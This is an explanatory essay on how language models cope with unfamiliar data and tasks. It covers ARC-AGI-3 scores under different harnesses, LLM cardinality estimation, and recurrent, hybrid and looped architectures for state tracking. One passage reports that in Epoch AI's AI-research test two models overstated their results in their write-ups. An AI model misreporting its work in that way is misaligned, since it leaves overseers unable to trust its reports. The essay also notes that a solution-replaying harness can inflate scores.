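Two of these quantities, σ and ν, can be estimated from the data. σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from the text, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three describe the missing facts. C_Y is high if those facts would explain much of the unpredictable part of the loss, C_D is high if they would change the weights greatly, and ρ is high if the two effects are correlated.

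In the example, the loss differs from its average of 0.18 by 0.08 for novices and 0.32 for experts, so σ = 0.16. The weights are all 1, so ν = 1. Knowing who sent a request would explain all the variation in loss, so C_Y = 1. It would also change the weights to 0.25 for novices and 4 for experts, so C_D = 1.5. Loss and weight would both be higher for experts and lower for novices, so ρ = 1. The bound is then 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.24, which equals the gap between 0.18 and 0.42.

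In practice nobody knows the last three values. A developer has to choose plausible ones, for instance by comparison with facts that the data does record, and then train the model to do well in the worst case those values allow. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael report that this improved performance on the new data compared with standard weighting. This training makes a model more cautious about missing information but doesn't supply it. If the request included "I am an expert", the model could use that directly.

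Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many rows the query will return so that it can choose a fast way to find them. Machine-learning models can make these estimates, but many work poorly when the data or the kinds of query change. Someone then has to retrain them, often after running many new queries to collect the correct row counts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models be a Cardinality Estimator?*, fine-tuned language models to estimate how many rows match a query, and put facts about the database into the prompt. For each column in the query, the prompt gives the range of values, the most common ones and the number of distinct ones. It also includes estimates from other programs. For example, one query counts the badges held by users with at least zero upvotes. The prompt shows that the lowest number of upvotes is zero, so the condition excludes nobody.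 It also shows that the badge table has 79,851 rows, which is the answer if every badge has an owner.

When the database changes, the facts in the prompt change too, so the weights can stay the same. Liu and colleagues report that their models beat earlier methods in almost all settings, including with query patterns and databases absent from training, but they found that initial fine-tuning was essential. Some of the robustness may also come from the other programs' estimates, including those from a model designed for unfamiliar databases. When the language model's own estimate was far from these estimates, the software prompted it to try again.

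## Adapting to new tasks with fixed weights

The database models didn't need retraining because other software put current facts into their prompts. In many tasks, nobody can supply the facts, so the model has to find them itself. The ARC-AGI-3 games are designed to require this. Several groups have run the same models on the games with different harnesses, which makes the games a good test of how far a model can adapt with fixed weights.

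### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, built 135 of these games and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic interaction, and later levels combine several mechanics.

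The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check whether two games were too similar, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

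The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took when they first played. If people finish a level in h actions and the model finishes it in a actions, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

(The paper's formula squares the result after taking the minimum, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.) An unfinished level scores zero. The first level has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of the levels completed.

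A model that finishes the first three levels of a six-level game in as many actions as people took scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 7%. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level just inside this limit would score only 4%. A model that scores near zero has therefore played badly, but it may still have finished some levels.

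ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who tried the games, each seeing a game only once. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two people completed each one. Individual players completed only 145 of their 342 attempts at the public games (42%), and only 2 of 14 attempts at a game called bp35.

The human action count for a level is the median among people who finished it, so an average person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

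Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, and another 55 for its competition. Scores on the public and semi-private games are hard to compare. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its 2026 paper, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy.

### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

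In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games and found three common kinds of failure.

The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan.

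The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 identified ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout because of a loose resemblance, and then wasted moves testing Breakout's rules. Of the models' failures, this one most clearly comes from the training data.

Finally, a model could pass a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level could be passed despite that mistake. On the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching places, Opus 4.7 built on the same belief and never recovered.

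ARC Prize had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because the standard tests did not return its reasoning. ARC Prize instead ran it in a separate mode that prompted it to explain what it was doing, and it may have played somewhat differently when it earned its official score.

### What the standard harness left out

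OpenAI found in July 2026 that the harness, rather than the model's own limits, caused a good part of the low score of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again before each action.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids, while games can last hundreds of moves.

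OpenAI first kept the private reasoning, then replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. With both changes and the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports that each change helped but gives a score only for the two combined, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

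OpenAI trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning. Removing that access therefore added a second distribution shift to the one caused by the unfamiliar games, and part of the improvement came from restoring access. So although the model's weights don't change during a game, its ability to learn as it plays depends on earlier training in using its own notes and reasoning.

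Lost reasoning may also explain some of GPT-5.5's failures. In the game ar25, it correctly identified that objects moved as mirror images, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A player that forgot its reasoning after every move could easily do this. Opus 4.7's mistaken idea about clicking is harder to explain this way because the model kept it for too long.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize later made a similar comparison on the semi-private games using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize ran Astra with the standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning and compacts its history. The table is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

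| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and extra reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Reasoning longer before each move only partly made up for the missing memory. The best run with the standard harness also cost more, at $26,098 compared with $18,817 for the best run with the adapter.

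Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning in the standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

### Newer models and better harnesses

The next table separates the two causes of the rise in scores. The second column compares older and newer models on the standard harness, and each row compares harnesses with the model's weights fixed.

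| Model | Standard harness, semi-private games | Standard harness, public games | Other harnesses, public games | Other harnesses, semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's settings), 95.35% (Schema) | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | | 99.95% (Strands), 100% (AVO) | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | | | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

Schema, Strands and AVO are more elaborate harnesses from three different groups. The Schema score is its makers' own figure, quoted by westurner in a forum comment. NVIDIA built AVO, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness made with a publicly available software kit. NVIDIA and Strands Agents both compare their results with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score comes from the semi-private games, so the harness alone doesn't explain the difference. The comparison for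 GPT-5.6 Sol is more direct because all three of its higher scores come from the public games.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effects of the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. This is still a huge improvement in two months, and the standard harness doesn't explain it.

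The standard harness changed earlier in the year. At launch, its prompt included a request for "the exact action you want to take" and a note that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. A later version includes an explicit invitation for the model to write notes for itself. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced this alongside a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, then the record. The change therefore came after GPT-5.5's test and before GPT-5.6 Sol's, and some of the rise from 0.43% to 7.8% may be due to the better prompt. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came after the change.

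ARC Prize had also relaxed the scoring in April. It began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best, and it raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. This added about half a percentage point to scores, which matters a good deal for models scoring below 1% but hardly at all for later models.

Newer weights helped, but it is less clear what the models had learned. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's improvement, and that training aimed at this kind of task is a plausible factor. If developers train a model on thousands of similar games, ARC-AGI-3 becomes less unfamiliar to it, and a higher score is weaker evidence of how it handles novelty.

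ARC Prize had already found signs of this in its older puzzles. They represent colours by numbers, and Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt had not given it this code. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. This problem affects a comparison of two harnesses much less, because the model's training is the same in both.

These scores don't strictly measure brittleness, because there is no familiar version of an ARC-AGI-3 game on which the models did well before. But a model that scores 13.3% with one harness and 95.35% with another, on the same games and with the same weights, had abilities that the first harness did not bring out. Low scores on games of this kind therefore don't show that the weights have to change.

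### Working out the rules by writing a program

The more elaborate harnesses let a model write and run its own code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in one of these, called PRO-LONG, and the way it played follows the steps a scientist might take with an unknown device:

1. Try some actions and record the grid before and after each one.
2. Write a program that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid.
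3. Run the program on all the recorded moves and compare its predictions with what happened.
4. Correct the program wherever it was wrong.
5. Use the program to search for a series of moves that should complete the level, and play them until the game does something unexpected.

Suppose a player presses the same key three times, and each time a blue square moves four cells to the right. The model writes the rule "add 4 to the column". The rule predicts that a fourth press will move the square to column 16, but the square stays at column 12, next to a grey cell. The model adds the condition that grey cells block movement, and checks that the new rule still explains the first three presses.

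Once the program is right, planning is easy. With four possible directions, there are 4¹⁰ or about a million different series of ten moves. But a square that moves four cells at a time on a 64-by-64 grid has only 16 × 16 = 256 possible positions, and a search program needs to visit each of them only once. None of this affects the score, because ARC Prize counts only actions in the game itself. (Games with several moving objects have many more possible states, so their searches can take much longer.)

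In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then wrote one for the rules of combat, one to predict the movements of patrols, and one to compare those predictions with the actual game. Models can write many such programs. The agent in the Strands harness wrote 734 scripts for 25 games, about 29 per game.

Strands keeps the history of the game in a separate log, and the model retrieves only the parts it needs. OpenAI found that old observations disappeared in the standard harness. The log preserves them without filling the prompt with hundreds of grids.

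The strongest models may not need to run code. ARC Prize gives models no tools in either of its own harnesses, yet Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Instead of a program, it wrote rules and plans in its own shorthand. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order to make them. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

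### Open-weight and smaller models

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best models with downloadable weights, on a long series of ARC-AGI-3 games. The model solved 25.8% of the levels on its own, with no memory between moves, and 65.8% with a harness.

The harness could also store notes for use in later games. To test whether the notes helped, the experimenters compared it with a version whose stored memory they wiped. Both versions solved 65.8% of the levels. The version with notes used 13% less effort than the wiped version on a test of games it had already seen, but no less on new games.

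The harness therefore helped Kimi to play each game, but the model did not become better at learning new games in general. A person who has played twenty unfamiliar puzzle games is probably a little better at the next one. Each method played the series only once, and the result might be different with better notes or a stronger model. On present evidence, though, models with fixed weights can learn well within a task, but building a lasting skill from one task to the next is much harder.

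A good harness can help small models too. Tufa Labs was one of the winners of a competition that ARC Prize held in June 2026, using Qwen 3.6 27B, which is small enough to run locally. The group let the model write its own Python code and found that it performed worse with hand-designed tools.

Some small models need more help, particularly with reading the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a program that finds the objects in a grid and passes a short description to the model. At the start of one game, for example, it reports two identical light-blue squares in the same rows. The project also let models delegate work to helper agents, but those that use about 6 billion weights at a time never did so productively.

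The 2026 paper by ARC Prize concludes, by contrast, that difficulty reading the grid does not hold back the leading models, since the right harness could raise one model's score on a game from zero to nearly perfect without changing how the grid was presented. The two findings are compatible because a harness can make up for an ability that a small model lacks, but it does not help a model that already has the ability and may even hinder it.

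In *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals explaining them. The score of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 37% to 96% after it read the manuals. Because the manuals revealed the rules, the higher score doesn't measure how well Gemini handles unfamiliar games. But it does show that Gemini could play the games well once it knew how they worked, and that its main difficulty had been working out the rules.

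ARC Prize's late 2026 results show the same difficulty in many models besides DeepSeek's. The three leading models score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, but several smaller or cheaper ones score below 6%, even though they do fairly well on ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
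| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this gap may come from the harness, because the results page does not list which harness each model used. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above the 62.7% that Astra scored with the standard harness, so at least some of the high scores seem to come from the Provider Adapter. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the models would require running the smaller ones with equally good memory.

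### Objections to the harness results

Most of the highest harness scores come from the 25 public games, which harness designers can study in advance. ARC Prize has shown the danger by releasing a harness that replays human solutions and scores 100% on these games. Even an honest designer may pick tools and instructions that happen to suit the public games.

Before launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that the benefits of such harnesses don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

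That conclusion seems too strong. tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers could see, so the harness did help with at least one new game. bp35 is also exceptionally hard, even for people. Only 2 of 14 completed it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The benefits carried over unevenly, which is a good reason to distrust a score from a few hand-picked games. In March 2026, the Duke team reported an average of 50.2% over all 25 public games on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. At the time, the best model with the standard harness scored 0.50% on the semi-private games.

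*Memento 3* (2026) raises a related problem. Strong models can now finish all or nearly all of the public games with several harnesses, so a perfect score no longer shows which part of a harness was useful. To find out, researchers would need to compare harnesses using the same model and the same amount of reasoning, repeat each run, and test on games nobody has seen.

Astra's result with the Provider Adapter is the most convincing because it avoids much of this. The games were semi-private, ARC Prize ran the test, and the adapter contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3. It uses general features that OpenAI offers to any developer. Outsiders still can't check everything, because only OpenAI can see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

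The second objection is that a harness may contain a good deal of human intelligence. If an engineer works out that players should test every key, list the objects and look for symmetry, and puts those instructions into the harness, the engineer has done part of the adapting. ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official results for this reason.

How far this objection applies depends on the harness. A program that picks out the objects in a grid does part of the task for the model, whereas keeping the model's own reasoning adds nothing the model didn't produce itself. People who take the human tests also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the standard harness arguably put models at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts that different providers will use different settings, "as long as the settings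 and the cost are clearly reported".

ARC Prize's human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. A model that uses code to search thousands of positions before making a move has an advantage over them that the number of actions doesn't measure. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of a model together with its tools.

The third objection is that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single wrong prediction proves that a rule is wrong or incomplete. Most real tasks are less predictable. If an action worked only 80% of the time, even someone who knew the rule would correctly predict 20 results in a row only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). The model would need to judge whether a failure was due to chance or to a misunderstanding, and the simple loop of predicting and correcting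 would no longer be enough. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

### When feedback is not enough

In Sharma and Chopra's experiments with rare programming languages, GPT-5.4 still scored very low after several rounds of error messages, so whether feedback helps a model depends largely on the kind it receives. Every action in a game reveals something about the rules, but an error message may show that a program is wrong without showing much about how to write a correct one. A model with no working program to build on can use up all its attempts without making progress.

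GPT-5.4 is also an old model, and it scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3 when the games came out. The leading models have since become much better at the games, and they may have improved on rare languages too. GPT-5.4's low scores on the rare languages show that five rounds of feedback did not make up for its lack of practice in them, but they don't rule out that another harness could.

Contamination could explain any good score on questions with known answers, but it can't explain a proof that nobody had found before. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that mathematicians had studied since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, if a network stays in one piece when any single link is removed, we can choose a set of closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. For example, the outlines of a triangular pyramid's four faces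 form such a set, because each of the six edges borders two faces.

GPT-5.6 Sol could not have memorised this proof, so the model must be able to combine what it has learned in new ways. But its training had covered the rules of mathematics and a great many proofs. Among the four degrees of novelty, an original proof is therefore an extraordinary case of a new combination, not a new environment. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in new environments, the same model scored 7.8% with the standard harness.

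GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly when the research group Epoch AI asked it to invent a new way of training AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI compared the model's results with those of a method that people had recently devised and the model had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

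The test covered one research problem, and the human method may have been unusually good. Still, the models had tools, time and feedback, and they did not match it. The results may differ from those in mathematics partly because mathematical ideas are easier to check. A faulty step in a proof is wrong regardless of who looks at it, and a model can test a line of argument many times at little cost. A training experiment costs money, its result varies by chance, and the researcher has to decide what it means. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both interpreted their results badly, and a harness that preserves a model's conclusions will also preserve the mistaken ones.

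## Whether a different architecture is needed

Better harnesses have not fixed every failure, and the network's architecture could cause some of those that remain. Researchers could test this by training two architectures on the same data with the same amount of computation, running them in the same harness, and giving both the same altered problems. If both did equally well on familiar problems but only one kept its accuracy on the altered ones, the difference would have to come from the architecture. A high score for a new architecture is much weaker evidence, because new architectures tend to come with new training methods.

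### Tracking swaps

A shell game illustrates the theoretical argument against the transformer. Five cups stand in a row, each over a different object, and someone swaps two cups at a time. If positions 1 and 2 swap and then positions 2 and 3, the object that began in position 1 ends in position 3. If the order is reversed, it ends in position 2. Because the order matters, a player can't work out where an object ends up by counting how often each pair of positions was swapped.

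A person remembers the current arrangement and updates it after every swap. A transformer that answers immediately keeps no running record and instead processes all the swaps together through a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that such a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length.

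Tracking swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other tracking task in the same family can be converted into this one. If NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, no transformer that answers immediately can track swaps over lists of every length. Most theorists believe NC¹ does contain such problems, but this had not been proven as of spring 2026.

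The limit applies to arbitrarily long lists, so a large model need not fail on a list of ordinary length. A transformer could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 128 swaps, because 2⁷ = 128, and even small language models have more than seven layers.

A chain of thought removes the limit. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, the next step depends only on that arrangement and one new swap. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so 1,200 facts cover every possible step.

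Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from the number of steps it writes for an input of length n.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but probably not whether two points in a directed network are connected |
| About n | Any task of tracking a fixed number of states, including the swaps |
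| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, as it does for sorting, finding shortest routes and most other algorithms people use. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, by writing one token for each of its steps. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network scales its activations.

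It can also take an impractical amount of text. An algorithm that needs n² steps would require 100 million tokens for an input of length 10,000.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned the shell game into Python code that shuffles five variables and sometimes prints part of the result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer, on sequences of 64 commands. Its accuracy fell rapidly as the prints became less frequent. It did not learn to follow commands that rearranged all five variables at once, even though a solution should have fitted within the model's depth, since 64 commands need only six rounds of pairing.

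### Layers with a running memory

A recurrent neural network keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it after each token. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to process tokens one after another. Linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models, use a simpler update that computers can calculate for many tokens in parallel.

Because of the simpler update, early designs of this kind, such as Mamba, have the same theoretical limit as transformers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) showed that a single layer could learn to combine rearrangements with a small extension that makes the update depend on the input.

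DeltaNet, a later design, shows how such an update can work. For each token, the layer chooses a direction k of length 1 and a strength c, and multiplies its memory by I − c·kkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Suppose the memory has two slots and k = (1, −1)/√2. The multiplier is then:

```
c = 1          c = 2
½  ½           0  1
½  ½           1  0
```

With c = 1, both slots receive the average of the two old values, so the difference between them is lost. With c = 2, the two values swap places. DeltaNet originally limited c to between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) raised the upper limit to 2.

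Siems and colleagues compared this extended DeltaNet with the original version and a transformer. All three had 280 million weights and trained on the same 15,000 Python sessions, which had up to 64 commands. The test sessions had 128 commands and longer gaps between prints. The extended DeltaNet learned the task and carried it over to the longer sessions in all five training runs, while the other two failed.

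They also traced the ability to one part of the twelfth layer, which almost always used c close to 2. Limiting c to its original range in that part sharply lowered accuracy, but doing so in any other part of the layer had no effect.

This comes close to the ideal test, because the models had the same data and size and only one design succeeded. But the transformer never learned to track the variables, so its accuracy could not fall on longer sessions. Writing down the arrangement would also make the task possible for a transformer in theory, but the models had to answer without doing so.

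A fixed memory can't hold every detail of a long text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a list of ones and zeros and a set of variables that each held a position in the list. After a series of swaps between the variables, the model had to look up the entry at one variable's position. The transformer could look up entries but lost track of the swaps, while the recurrent network tracked the swaps but forgot entries in long lists. A hybrid with both kinds of layer stayed almost perfect at every length tested. When they limited c to the original range, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% with 128 swaps, barely better than guessing.

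Hybrids may also need to generate less text to solve a problem. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that a hybrid can solve some problems with a shorter chain of thought than a transformer needs. A transformer can still solve these problems if it generates more text.

Real programs are harder to follow than a shell game because the reader often can't see what happened. For example, a line of code may swap a and b only if a random number is below 0.5. The reader must then treat both orders as equally likely until a later print statement shows which is right. Siems and colleagues show that linear recurrent networks can lose track of such probabilities, and that older, nonlinear ones may do better. They also report that the improvements in state tracking have brought only modest gains on real tasks.

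Even in the simple game, small errors in the update can build up. If each update shrinks the memory by 1%, less than 1% of the original signal is left after 500 updates. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* suggests a similar cause for models whose accuracy suddenly dropped beyond a certain length.

DeltaNet's memory is also a limited form of a layer that keeps learning during use. Each token can replace the value stored under a key, while the trained weights stay fixed. But the memory starts empty with each new text, so the model can't use it to build a lasting skill across tasks.

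### A comparison at full size

Merrill, Li and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, also trained Olmo Hybrid, a full language model, to compare with the institute's existing transformer, Olmo 3 7B. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion weights, against 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and replaces three quarters of the attention layers with a version of DeltaNet. It reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens.

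That impressive saving shows how quickly the model learns, but not how well it copes with unfamiliar problems. Results were mixed on tests that were not used to develop Olmo 3. The final version of the hybrid scored 41.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 37.2% for the final version of Olmo 3, but the hybrid did slightly worse on a programming test and a mathematics test.

The clearest difference was on long texts. RULER scores models at several text lengths on tasks that require finding and using information in the text.

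| Model and position method | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 70.9 | −26.0% |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 76.9 | −17.1% |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 85.0 | −7.8% |

YaRN and DroPE are ways of handling position in long texts. Attention alone doesn't register the order of tokens, so most transformers add a position encoding. A common one, RoPE, rotates each token's representation by an angle that depends on its position, and very long texts produce rotations the model hasn't learned to use. YaRN adjusts the rotations for longer texts, while DroPE removes them late in training. Merrill and colleagues suggest that DroPE suits a hybrid model because its recurrent layers already keep track of order.

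When both models used YaRN, the hybrid scored 6 points higher than Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens. Switching the hybrid to DroPE added another 8 points, so the position method made at least as much difference as the recurrent layers. There is no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so we can't tell whether a pure transformer would have gained as much.

The two models differed in more than architecture. The hybrid used a slightly different mixture of data in the later part of its training and twice the batch size. Both models had also trained on long texts, so the longer inputs were not entirely new to them. Longer tasks are harder, but that applies to both models and can't explain why one model's performance fell more than the other's.

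In smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues trained models of 60 million to about a billion weights with the same data and settings. From these they project that a transformer needs 1.3 to 1.9 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss. They argue that a design that can represent more kinds of task should learn more from each token. This is a good reason to build hybrids, but the experiments measured average loss on ordinary text and did not test for brittleness.

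### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same few layers repeatedly. Four layers repeated eight times, for example, process the text as often as 32 separate layers would, with an eighth of the weights. The number of repetitions can also grow with the problem, so the model can exceed the fixed depth of an ordinary transformer without generating extra text.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compared ordinary and looped transformers on adding binary numbers. Ordinary transformers learned to add numbers of the lengths they were trained on but did much worse on longer ones. Some looped models stayed accurate on much longer numbers, while others with the same design collapsed soon after the training lengths. On longer numbers, the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.122 for looped models and at most 0.009 for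 ordinary ones. The comparison also favors the looped models, because each was scored at the repetition that gave its best result, and a user wouldn't know which repetition that was.

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for expressions with nested brackets. Models trained on one or two levels of nesting fell, on one task, from 100% accuracy at two levels to 10% at three, even though the experimenters supplied the true depth. Accuracy collapsed similarly with each of three position encodings. A specially built looped model stayed exact at ten levels, so the failures came from what the standard models had learned and how they were built, not from looping itself.

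*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that repetitions beyond a model's training depth may improve its answers only within a limited range. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey, describes strong results on longer inputs when the number of repetitions grows with the problem. Looping allows a model to learn a general procedure, but training can still produce one that works only at familiar lengths.

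### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Singapore company Sapient made the best-known claim for a new architecture in June 2025. Its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had only 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 puzzles, yet it scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. HRM has a slow module meant to plan and a fast one that works out details. An outer loop feeds the result back into the model so it can refine its answer.

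In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The hierarchy therefore contributed little, and HRM's additional computation may explain part of the remaining gap.

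The outer loop mattered far more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. When both were tested with a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. The loop is a kind of recurrence, so this result counts against the hierarchy but not against recurrent designs in general.

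HRM's training data also included the solved examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers to the test questions. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. At test time the model receives a grid and a code number for the puzzle, but no examples. It must have learned in training which rule belongs to that number, so it can't attempt a puzzle it wasn't trained on. HRM is therefore a form of test-time training and doesn't show that a new design can adapt with fixed weights.

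### Smaller and simpler models

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and 7 million weights. TRM keeps a draft answer and working notes, both as lists of numbers. In each cycle it updates the notes six times and then revises the answer. Three cycles make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. The two layers run 21 times per step, so each step is equivalent to 42 layers.

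TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek-R1. But TRM had trained on examples from the test puzzles, while R1 had to work from a prompt, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the two designs.

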